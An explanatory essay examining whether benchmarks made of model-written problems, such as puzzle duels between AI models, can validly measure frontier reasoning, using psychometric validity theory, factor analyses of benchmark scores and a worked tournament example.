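# Can benchmarks with no human-written problems measure frontier reasoning?

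## What these benchmarks are and what it means for one to be valid

A benchmark is a set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare models and follow progress. People supplied the problems in the best-known benchmarks, which are called expert-authored if human specialists wrote or selected the problems. Some newer benchmarks are model-generated, meaning that AI models write every problem, a program checks the answers, and the results rank the models. Whether such a ranking shows how well the strongest models reason is a question about measurement, of a kind psychologists were working on in the 1950s.

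*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the key. Psychologists call the phenomenon a construct and each problem an item. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so researchers have to use the score on the items as a proxy. Kearns (2026) complains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report the score as if it were the ability.

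### Why developers want problems that no person wrote

Expert-written questions are expensive. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions to write *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 questions across more than a hundred subjects. They offered co-authorship to anyone whose question was accepted, and a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They tested every submission on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Some 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions, which people with graduate degrees then reviewed in two rounds. The full cost was higher than the prize money, since much of this labour earned academic credit instead of cash.

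The resulting questions did not stay hard for long. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full exam, at 8.0%. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the results table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 74.2% with tools.

Those two figures are not directly comparable, because "with tools" means that the model may search the web and run code, among other things. An online summary that shares the exam's title, *Humanity’s Last Exam*, lists an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, so tools may account for about eight points. The starting score was also low partly because Phan and colleagues had removed the questions that models of the day got right. Neither point changes the overall picture much. In 22 months,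 models went from solving almost none of a test that drew on a thousand specialists to solving three-quarters of it. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

Models now get high scores on other human-designed tests too. On the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88% for Claude Fable 5. An Anthropic model had scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026. For ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 97.5% on the first version, 90.4% on the second and 30.2% on the third. Developers who rely on such tests have to keep commissioning new ones.

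As a benchmark ages, it also risks contamination, which is a rise in score because a model's training included the test items or close equivalents. People also make mistakes in answer keys. Problems that models write on demand seem to solve both the expense and the ageing. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) ran a tournament in which 18 models set each other puzzles, and they compare its cost of about $2,400 with the exam's prize pool. This comparison slightly favours the tournament, because the exam's questions can be reused to test any later model, while adding a model to the tournament's ranking requires new matches. Even so, the prize pool was about two hundred times larger than the tournament's cost.

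### Four kinds of generated item

"Generated" covers at least four practices, and they differ in how much of the problem a person has already supplied.

A developer can give a model only a subject and a format and ask it to write questions with answers. Few projects do exactly this. *BenchBench* (Zheng, 2026) first extracts structured "domain cards" from existing benchmarks, then has several models write test suites to fixed quotas and a panel of models answer them. The questions are new, but the outline of each subject comes from earlier tests.

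A model can also rewrite items that people wrote, by translating or paraphrasing them or by changing the names and numbers. Kearns cites several studies in which a paraphrase, or a change of names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Rewriting can also make an item invalid. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) sampled items from Icelandic tests and found that fewer than 10% of those from a machine-translated version of MMLU, a broad academic exam, were valid. Question-and-answer pairs written by a model and then corrected by people were much better, but still contained errors. By the study's own account, the MMLU sample was small and its raters did not agree well. The tests also differ in both the origin of their items and the use of human correction, so the comparison cannot show which of these improved the results.

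Some benchmarks use human-written programs, rather than AI models, to generate problems. For *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) wrote generators for 44 tasks. Each generator takes parameters and a random seed and produces a problem, such as a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 3 to 12 disks or a Sudoku with 30 to 50 empty cells. Solver programs then confirm that the problem has exactly one answer or list every valid answer. Each task has more than 10<sup>15</sup> possible instances, so a given one is very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. The model may well have trained on other Sudokus, which Srivastava and colleagues count as legitimate learning. Because people chose the tasks, this kind of test is not a model-generated benchmark in the sense used here, even though no one wrote the individual problems.

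Lastly, models can write problems to defeat each other. In Henniger and Poesia's tournament, one model, the proposer, writes a short program that returns true or false and must also supply an input that makes it return true. The other model, the solver, then looks for such an input. The difficulty comes from this competition rather than from a request for "hard" questions.

People make a good many decisions in all four cases:

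| Kind of item | Format | Instructions | Checker | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes from nothing, or nearly (Zheng) | Quotas for each test suite | Prompts, plus domain cards from existing benchmarks | Exact, numeric or symbolic matching where possible; elsewhere a model that marks to a rubric | A grid of answering models against authoring models, with quality flags on items |
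| A model rewrites human items (the Icelandic translations) | Same as the original | The change to make, here translation | The original answer key | Same as the original |
| A human-written program generates items (Srivastava and colleagues) | 44 types of task | Parameter ranges for each task | Direct computation, or solvers that list all valid answers | Share of correct answers, over three evaluations |
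| Models write items to defeat each other (Henniger and Poesia) | A Python function that returns true or false | Prompts for both roles, 14 rounds, partial view of the opponent's earlier rounds | Running the function on the proposed input; errors and timeouts count as failures | Proposer scores if only its own answer works; solver scores if the proposer's answer fails; otherwise a draw |

Humans therefore still design most of the benchmark apart from the problems themselves, and their choices determine which ability the score reflects. Under the scoring rule in the last row, a model that solves its opponent's puzzle earns only a draw. To win a round, it must write a puzzle that its opponent fails to solve, or face an opponent that botches its own puzzle. Writing such puzzles may be a different skill from solving them. Zheng found only a weak correlation between models' skill at designing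 tests and their skill at answering them. The format also limits which abilities can be measured. A puzzle checked by a program can be extremely hard, but it can't test diagnosis or judgement between two interpretations of evidence unless someone first reduces the task to a condition that code can check.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated runs of the same test agree. To estimate it, Henniger and Poesia resampled their results at random many times and recomputed the ranking each time. The same two models came first and second, in that order, in 97% of the resamples, but the same three models made up the top three in only 61%, so third place is much less reliable. A reliable ranking doesn't necessarily measure reasoning. Ranking models by the average length of their answers might be just as repeatable.

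The ranking by length lacks construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about using its results to make claims about "logical reasoning". They also point to benchmarks that borrow from AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large, awkward numbers.

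Researchers usually support a claim of construct validity with correlations. Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct. *Benchmark^2* (2026) gives a small example of this agreement failing. Of three mathematics benchmarks, one ranks a model above a rival, and the other two consistently reverse that order. Most people would doubt the first benchmark, but the other two could share a flaw that it avoids.

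Discriminant validity is the companion requirement that a test agree less well with tests of different constructs. Suppose a new reasoning test ranks models in the same order as an existing reasoning test, but a spelling test also produces that order. The agreement between the reasoning tests is then much weaker evidence that the new one measures reasoning, since all three may reflect something broader. This is a concern for language models because, when Kearns examined statistical methods that extract underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, the "abilities" were often proxies for model size.

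Criterion validity is agreement between benchmark scores and an outcome that matters in its own right. For a benchmark of medical exam questions, that outcome might be how much a model helps doctors in practice. This is the most persuasive of these checks and the hardest to carry out. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, gives some reason to want it for exam-style benchmarks. It argues that expert-written benchmarks have drifted towards artificial difficulty, with questions whose answers no one needs and the test maker already knows. The same objection applies to a puzzle duel, where the rules require the proposer to know an answer.

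### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues' review is the best survey of actual practice. It started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a small language model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

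Model-written items were already common, appearing in 31.2% of the benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for new handmade items and 42.6% for items from older benchmarks. These groups overlap, since only about a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source. Benchmarks made entirely of model-written items must have been rare. They can have been at most 7.7% of the total, because that was the share of benchmarks that relied only on other benchmarks, the most common single source.

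Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, which is needed to assess convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, which readers need to tell real differences from noise. The review counts 31.2% of the articles as making a comparison with a more realistic setting (coincidentally the same as the share of model-written items). But the tallies in its appendix show 119 cases where reviewers deemed the benchmark realistic in itself and only 23 where the article made a separate comparison. The articles therefore provided almost no evidence of criterion validity.

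The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, and it stops at 2024, before the recent tournaments. It still establishes the customary standard, and a model-generated benchmark that reports both its stability and its agreement with other tests does more than most.

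### What a ranking of frontier models could be for

Agreement between two rankings usually comes as a single number, Spearman's rank correlation, or rho. It runs from -1, for exactly opposite orders, through 0, for no relation, to 1, for identical orders. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Take five models, and let the two tests disagree only about which is first and which is second. Two models are each one place out, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. If the tests instead disagree only about fourth and fifth place, rho is again 0.9.

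The formula doesn't show where in the ranking two tests disagree, which becomes a serious problem with more models. If two tests rank 18 models identically except that they put the top five in reverse order, rho is still 0.96. That agreement provides nearly all the information needed to sort the models roughly, but it doesn't help identify the best one.

"Frontier reasoning performance" can refer to more than one thing. One is the ranking of all models from weakest to strongest. This ranking is easiest to get right when it includes a mix of old and new, small and large models, because the gaps between them are wide enough to show up on many difficult tests.

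Another is the order of the strongest few models, which is usually what buyers, investors and rival developers care about. The gaps between these models are narrower, and the choice of task can reverse their order. In Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.1 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam by 65.6% to 57.2%, but loses to it on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, by 56.3% to 65.5%. To rank the leading models, a benchmark must be highly reliable among top scorers and measure a construct narrow enough that "better" has one meaning.

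The last is a statement of what the strongest models can do, rather than how they rank. A score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam supports the limited statement that, with tools, the model answers about three-quarters of a set of very hard academic questions with short, checkable answers. Phan and colleagues add that even a high score would not by itself show an ability to do research autonomously. Tournament ratings alone don't support any statement of this kind. Henniger and Poesia use Elo ratings, as in chess, setting one model at 1,000 and placing the others relative to it. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. If every model in the pool became better at writing and solving puzzles but the win rates stayed the same, the ratings would not change. Because the ratings are relative, the scale also has no upper limit. To learn from a tournament what the leading models can do,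 one would have to examine the puzzles and work out what it takes to solve them.

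## What agreement between two tests can prove: theory and statistics

The usual argument for a new benchmark is that it ranks models in much the same order as an established one, so if the established one measures reasoning, the new one does too. Henniger and Poesia argue similarly when they compare their tournament's ranking with those of expert-authored benchmarks. The argument can fail even if the established benchmark is an excellent test of reasoning, because both rankings may reflect something broader, as in the earlier spelling test example.

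### Two tests that share no specific skill

A factor model treats each score as a sum of quantities that nobody observes directly. Suppose that

A = g + a and B = g + b,

where g is a model's general capability, a is a skill that only test A rewards, and b is a skill that only test B rewards. Test A might be a puzzle duel, with a the knack of handling small Python puzzles, and B a science exam, with b the skill of reasoning through an experiment. Suppose also that g, a and b vary independently of one another across models. The tests then have only g in common, and the correlation between them is

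r = σ<sub>g</sub>² / (σ<sub>g</sub>² + σ<sub>s</sub>²),

where σ<sub>g</sub> is the standard deviation of g, a measure of how widely the models differ in it, and σ<sub>s</sub> is the standard deviation of each specific skill.

In a pool that runs from small old models to large new ones, general capability varies widely. Let σ<sub>g</sub> be 3 and σ<sub>s</sub> be 1. Each test has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, of which 9 comes from g, so the correlation is 9/10, or 0.90. The tests correlate this strongly even though skills a and b are unrelated. If b is the reasoning we care about, test A does not measure it, but many developers would take 0.90 as good evidence that the two tests measure the same ability.

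Partial correlation brings this out. It is the correlation that would remain between A and B among models with the same g:

r<sub>AB·g</sub> = (r<sub>AB</sub> − r<sub>Ag</sub> r<sub>Bg</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>Ag</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>Bg</sub>²)).

Each test here correlates with g at 3/√10, or about 0.95. The product of the two correlations is 0.90, which makes the numerator zero, so no agreement remains.

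Models at the frontier come close to this situation, because they differ much less in general capability than the whole pool does. Let σ<sub>g</sub> among them be 0.5 while the specific skills vary as before. The same two tests now correlate at 0.25/1.25, or only 0.20. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. (Rank correlations behave in nearly the same way. If the scores follow a normal distribution, Spearman's rho would be about 0.89 in the wide pool and 0.19 at the frontier.)

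The drop depends on the specific skills varying as much at the frontier as elsewhere. If their variation shrank in proportion to the variation in g, the correlation would stay at 0.90. The leaderboard data described below suggest that variation in the specific skills doesn't shrink nearly that much.

It helps to compare this case with one in which the tests do share something specific. Suppose half the variance of a and half the variance of b come from a common reasoning skill:

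| | All models (σ<sub>g</sub> = 3) | Frontier models (σ<sub>g</sub> = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The specific skills share nothing | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| The specific skills share half their variance | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A correlation over the wide pool barely separates the two hypotheses. With 18 models, as in Henniger and Poesia's tournament, the usual approximation gives a measured correlation of 0.90 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.96, so the data would fit either row. The frontier column separates them much better in principle, but there are never many frontier models at one time. With six models, a measured correlation of 0.60 has an interval from about −0.41 to 0.95. A high correlation over a wide pool is therefore weak evidence that two tests measure the same specific ability. The correlation may not hold among the best models, and checking that takes more models than usually exist.

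### What psychologists ask for besides a correlation

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws connecting it to other constructs and to observable things. They imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. To choose between the two explanations, a researcher has to find predictions on which they differ. If the test also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

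Cronbach and Meehl also held that one test can replace another only if the two correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own. The wide pool in the worked example doesn't meet this condition, since a correlation of 0.90 leaves 19% of each test's variance unshared, and at the frontier the unshared portion is 96%.

A correlation can also be too high. Designers of children's intelligence tests choose items on which older children do better, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an item that correlated at 0.95 with age, because clever young children should sometimes beat dull older ones. A reasoning benchmark that ranked AI models almost exactly by release date or size, the counterparts of age, would be open to the same suspicion.

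They also didn't think the established test should automatically be trusted over the new one. If two tests of the same construct disagree, the correlation can't show whether the problem is in either test or in how the construct is conceived. Their example is the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It later replaced that sense as the standard because it gave more regular results, such as steady melting points, and because physicists developed a theory that explained them. A model-generated benchmark could in principle replace the exams that developers first used to check it, but it would need to show regularities of its own as well as agree with the exams.

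For a model-generated benchmark, this approach calls for predictions that could turn out false. One is that the same model should score higher when it has more time to reason. Another is that practice on the puzzle format alone should not raise the score much, or, if it does, that the model should also improve at other reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Such experiments have an advantage over comparing rankings because they change one thing about a single model, whereas rankings compare models that differ in many ways.

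Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned convergent and discriminant validity into a procedure. They argue that any test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so scores can agree just because the tests share a method. They cite a study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected the raters' overall impressions of their classmates far more than either trait.

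Campbell and Fiske's remedy is a grid of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. Two measures of one trait by different methods should correlate substantially, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, whether those use different methods or the same one. The traits should also correlate with one another in a similar pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed even the easier requirements. Their classic example is a 1936 study of a test of "social intelligence". Parts of the test correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with parts of a mental alertness test that used similar tasks, so the study gave no support for social intelligence as a separate trait.

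For model-generated benchmarks, the smallest useful grid needs four tests:

| | Written by experts | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | An established reasoning exam | The new benchmark |
| Factual recall | An established knowledge exam | A model-written knowledge quiz |

The new benchmark should agree more closely with the reasoning exam than with either test of recall. The tests in the worked example would fail this requirement because the spelling test, written as C = g + c with the same variances, would correlate with A at 0.90, as B does.

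Campbell and Fiske add that the methods should be as independent as possible. Agreement between two very similar tests is a form of reliability, and it becomes evidence of validity only as the methods grow more different. A science exam and a puzzle duel differ in who wrote the problems, but they may still share text-only prompts, short checkable answers and the same settings for how long a model may think. A model that handles long stretches of thinking well could score higher on both for that reason. Agreement between them therefore lies somewhere between reliability and validity.

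In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) object to any emphasis on correlations. They say that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validation research should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. On this view, showing that a tournament measures reasoning means tracing how models get from puzzle to answer. The claim gains support if stronger models win because they find valid inputs by inference, and loses support if weaker models lose because they make syntax errors, even if the final ranking is identical in both cases.

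Cronbach and Meehl also recommended studying how people arrive at their answers. They mention a Navy aptitude test that turned out to draw on two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. But they treated such studies as one kind of evidence among several, whereas Borsboom and colleagues made them central. This stricter standard is hard to meet for AI models, because nobody has established that "reasoning" is a single attribute inside a model. It is still the right standard for a claim that a benchmark measures reasoning, and a benchmark can partly meet it, for instance by ruling out specific alternative causes of high scores.

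### One dimension accounts for most differences between models

So far g has been an assumption. Researchers have looked for it by analysing many models' scores on many benchmarks. Their methods go back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

Kearns recounts the early work on language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) labelled each task in HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, with the abilities it seemed to need. They then extracted three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, which left 591. They could not fit a statistical model based on a theory of human abilities, so they settled on one with a general factor that affected every test. Ruan and colleagues (2024)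 developed "observational scaling laws", which compress benchmark scores into a few dimensions and use these to forecast how well larger models will do on complex tasks.

More recent analyses include Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress. All of them find one dimension larger than the rest:

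| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM tasks | 33% of what the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | About 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | 72% of what the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
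| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |

Krakauer puts the usual figure for human test-takers at 40 to 60%. The percentages in the table aren't strictly comparable, because some studies used factor analysis, which sets aside the variation peculiar to each test, and others used principal component analysis, which doesn't. The percentages also depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's set covers web browsing, computer use and vision as well as mathematics, and its largest dimension accounts for much less of the variation than Krakauer's does on five well-known text benchmarks.

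The number of dimensions is less certain than the size of the largest. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but up to three factors exceed what random data would produce. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling a set of tests broad enough to cover human abilities, and AI researchers may need a different set.

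None of this establishes that a single ability causes the scores. A principal component is calculated from the scores, as a weighted sum with weights chosen to capture as much variation as possible. Borsboom (2006) criticises personality researchers who extract five components from questionnaires and then describe them as biological tendencies that cause behaviour. Krakauer draws the same distinction for AI. Scores might rise together because of some shared mechanism in the models, because developers train them on overlapping text, or because later models are better at everything.

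### Whether the general factor is size or date in disguise

Kearns's finding that extracted "abilities" are often proxies for model size comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested openly available models under uniform conditions. He used 4,395 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice problems that range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. When he predicted each score from model size alone and correlated the prediction errors, a form of partial correlation, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some, but not most, of the agreement between subtasks.

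In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, the dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared, and size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Calling the factor a "proxy" for size seems too strong, since more than half of its variation has some other source. Size might also cause a real general ability, in which case we would expect the factor to correlate with size.

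Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes model size as a variable. Size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with error allowed at both steps. It also replaces straight-line relationships with S-shaped curves that allow for lucky guesses. With these changes, three main factors replace the single dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns argues that including size explicitly is what exposes the general factor as illusory. But in his version with the S-shaped curves and no size variable, the three main factors explain 41%, 37% and 14%. The curves therefore seem to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. The three factors also still vary with size, so they could have a good deal in common with one another.

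The evidence on fit is also mixed. The structured model does better than the same model without size on two indices that combine goodness of fit with a penalty for complexity. It does slightly worse on measures of absolute fit, with an error of 0.068 against 0.062, though both errors are acceptable by the usual conventions.

Kearns also tested prediction, which matters more for ranking frontier models. He held out one subtask at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for size alone. His model beat theirs on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the difference came from a single subtask. Both methods clearly predicted much better than size alone, so benchmark scores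 contain information about capability that parameter count doesn't, though it is still unsettled how best to extract it.

Krakauer makes a similar adjustment for release date. On his five benchmarks, date alone explains between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores. After he removes this trend, the largest component still accounts for 77% of the variation, down from 90%, so models that score well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others. This is some of the better evidence that general capability reflects more than release date, although it comes from only 19 models.

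Krakauer also divides the models by period, using four benchmarks. The largest component explains 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. He takes the decline as a sign that models are specialising, but range restriction would produce the same pattern, and so would benchmarks on which every recent model scores near the maximum. The 64% figure also means very little because four models can yield at most three components, so the largest would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

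Another of his results shows a problem with partial correlation. When Krakauer subtracts the general component from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that the general component hides trade-offs between abilities. Much of this negative correlation is a product of the method. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's leftover scores must sum to roughly zero, and if they vary equally across benchmarks, their average correlation must be about −1/4. With only two benchmarks, the leftovers would be exact opposites. To hold g fixed meaningfully, researchers need a measure of it that doesn't come from the tests they are comparing. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions)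 still correlate at +0.59, which suggests that they share something beyond general capability.

### How the top of a ranking behaves

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of the simple model in *AI Cartography*. They compared six possible structures, using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks by more than 4,000 models on the leaderboard Kearns used. They preferred a structure in which every answer depends on a general factor and a separate factor for its benchmark, with all the factors uncorrelated. Apart from the noise in individual questions, this is the structure of A = g + a and B = g + b. It fitted the data better than a structure with unrelated benchmarks and no general factor, and it predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone.

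Unlike Kearns, Hardy and colleagues call the general factor real and stable, though they also find that it rises strongly with model size. Once they remove it, the remaining variation in reasoning benchmark scores hardly depends on size. The benchmarks' names are also an imperfect guide to what the questions have in common. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, some of the more flexible factor structures still fitted well.

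They then ranked the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average. The two rankings correlate at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly forty models in the top 1% stayed there. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

Any noisy measure would produce some of this turnover, because top models rank high partly through luck or tuning that suits the tests. The leaderboard also contains many slight variants of the same few models, which makes its top unusually crowded. Companies' flagship models are more distinct, so their order might be more stable. Even so, the turnover matches the worked example's prediction.

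### The Epoch Capabilities Index and what it leaves out

Epoch AI used the general factor to build its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (39 at the time of its analysis of "Claudiness") into one number per model. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each level of capability. It estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several benchmarks, so the index can compare models that never took the same one. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. A highly specialised model can get a low number even if it is excellent in its own field.

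Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so sharing a category adds only about 0.11. A new reasoning benchmark that correlates at 0.7 with an established one therefore agrees with it about as closely as a coding test would, even though coding is a different category. Developers should compare their correlations with 0.68 instead of with zero.

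The baseline depends on which models are in the pool. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its results for METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Its results for Fiction.liveBench start only in December 2024, so that benchmark's ranking can differ more from others. Because of this range restriction, two correlations are comparable only if they come from similar sets of models.

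Besides the general component, Epoch AI found a second one of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it tend to be good at operating software and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was among the lowest, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It is small, but it separates leading developers' models. A puzzle tournament might reward one developer's specialities more than another's, which would barely affect its correlation with another test across a wide pool of models but could decide which model comes first.

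### If one factor is all there is

A good reply to these objections is that a single ability may govern how well models reason. If so, any test that tracks that ability closely is useful, whatever its problems look like, and a cheap tournament that gave the same results as an expensive exam would be the better test.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, and developers can only raise or lower it. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not automatically make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees somewhat stronger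 evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, though they might do so even if skills transferred well.

The worked example suggests that longer tests could distinguish a deep world from a contingent one. In a deep world, a and b are only measurement noise, which longer tests reduce. With four times as many problems, the variance of each would fall from 1 to 0.25, and the correlation among frontier models would rise from 0.20 to 0.50. With sixteen times as many, it would reach 0.80. In a contingent world, a and b are real skills, so extra problems would measure them more precisely but leave the correlation at 0.20. Model-generated benchmarks are well suited to this test because more problems are easy to generate.

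Even in a deep world, a tournament is worth running only if it predicts reasoning better than simpler proxies such as release date and model size. In Krakauer's data, release date explains 72% of the variation in scores on GPQA Diamond, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. A high correlation over a wide pool of models is not enough to make a proxy useful, because release date can't help someone choose between two models released in the same week or show that a new model is worse than its predecessor.

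Epoch AI proposes another way to investigate the general factor, by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and seeing whether it correlates with general capability. Freshly generated puzzles are an obvious candidate, but this test assumes that they measure a distinct ability. The same correlation therefore can't also establish what they measure, as it does in the usual argument for a new benchmark. Evidence about what the puzzles measure has to come from elsewhere, starting with how the tournaments work and what the models write in them.

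## Tournaments in which models set problems for each other

Mathematicians in Renaissance Italy sometimes competed by setting each other problems. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest of 1535 in which Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each deposited thirty problems with a notary. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's, so Tartaglia showed skill at both solving and writing problems. Tournaments between AI models test the same two skills, and what their rankings mean depends on how the organisers combine the two skills.

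### A round of The Token Games

In Henniger and Poesia's tournament, the proposer receives the rules, the puzzles from earlier rounds of the duel, and an instruction to make its puzzle as hard as it can without repeating an old one. It then writes the puzzle, a Python function that takes a number or a piece of text and returns true or false, along with its own answer, called the sample solution.

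A program first runs the function on the sample solution. If the sample solution fails, the solver gets a point without attempting the puzzle. If it works, the solver receives the function without the proposer's explanation or the history of the duel, and submits its own input. The round is a draw if the solver's input works, and the proposer gets a point if it doesn't. Each model writes seven of a duel's 14 puzzles.

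In one round, DeepSeek V3.2 set a puzzle for Claude Haiku 4.5. The puzzle's function returned true for any whole number x such that x<sup>5</sup> leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. This is a miniature version of RSA, a common method of encryption. Such a puzzle is easy to write, since the proposer only has to choose a secret number, raise it to the fifth power and work out the remainder. Finding x from the remainder is harder. A solver can factor 1,022,117 into 1009 × 1013, use the factors to find that raising a number to the power 816,077 undoes the fifth power, and then raise 754,241 to that power and take the remainder.

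DeepSeek V3.2 chose 123,456 as its secret number but miscalculated the remainder, which should have been 995,348. The function therefore rejected the sample solution, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the point. With the correct remainder, the result would have depended on whether Claude Haiku 4.5 could find a working input. The puzzle as written did have an answer, 394,033, but DeepSeek V3.2 had not found it.

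Any input that works is acceptable, even if it differs from the proposer's sample solution. For another of DeepSeek V3.2's puzzles, the sample solution was 233,341,700,023, but GPT-5.5 earned a draw by answering 1, which also worked.

### From duels to ratings

Henniger and Poesia turn the results of duels into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by their results against each other. Each model i has a rating R<sub>i</sub>, and

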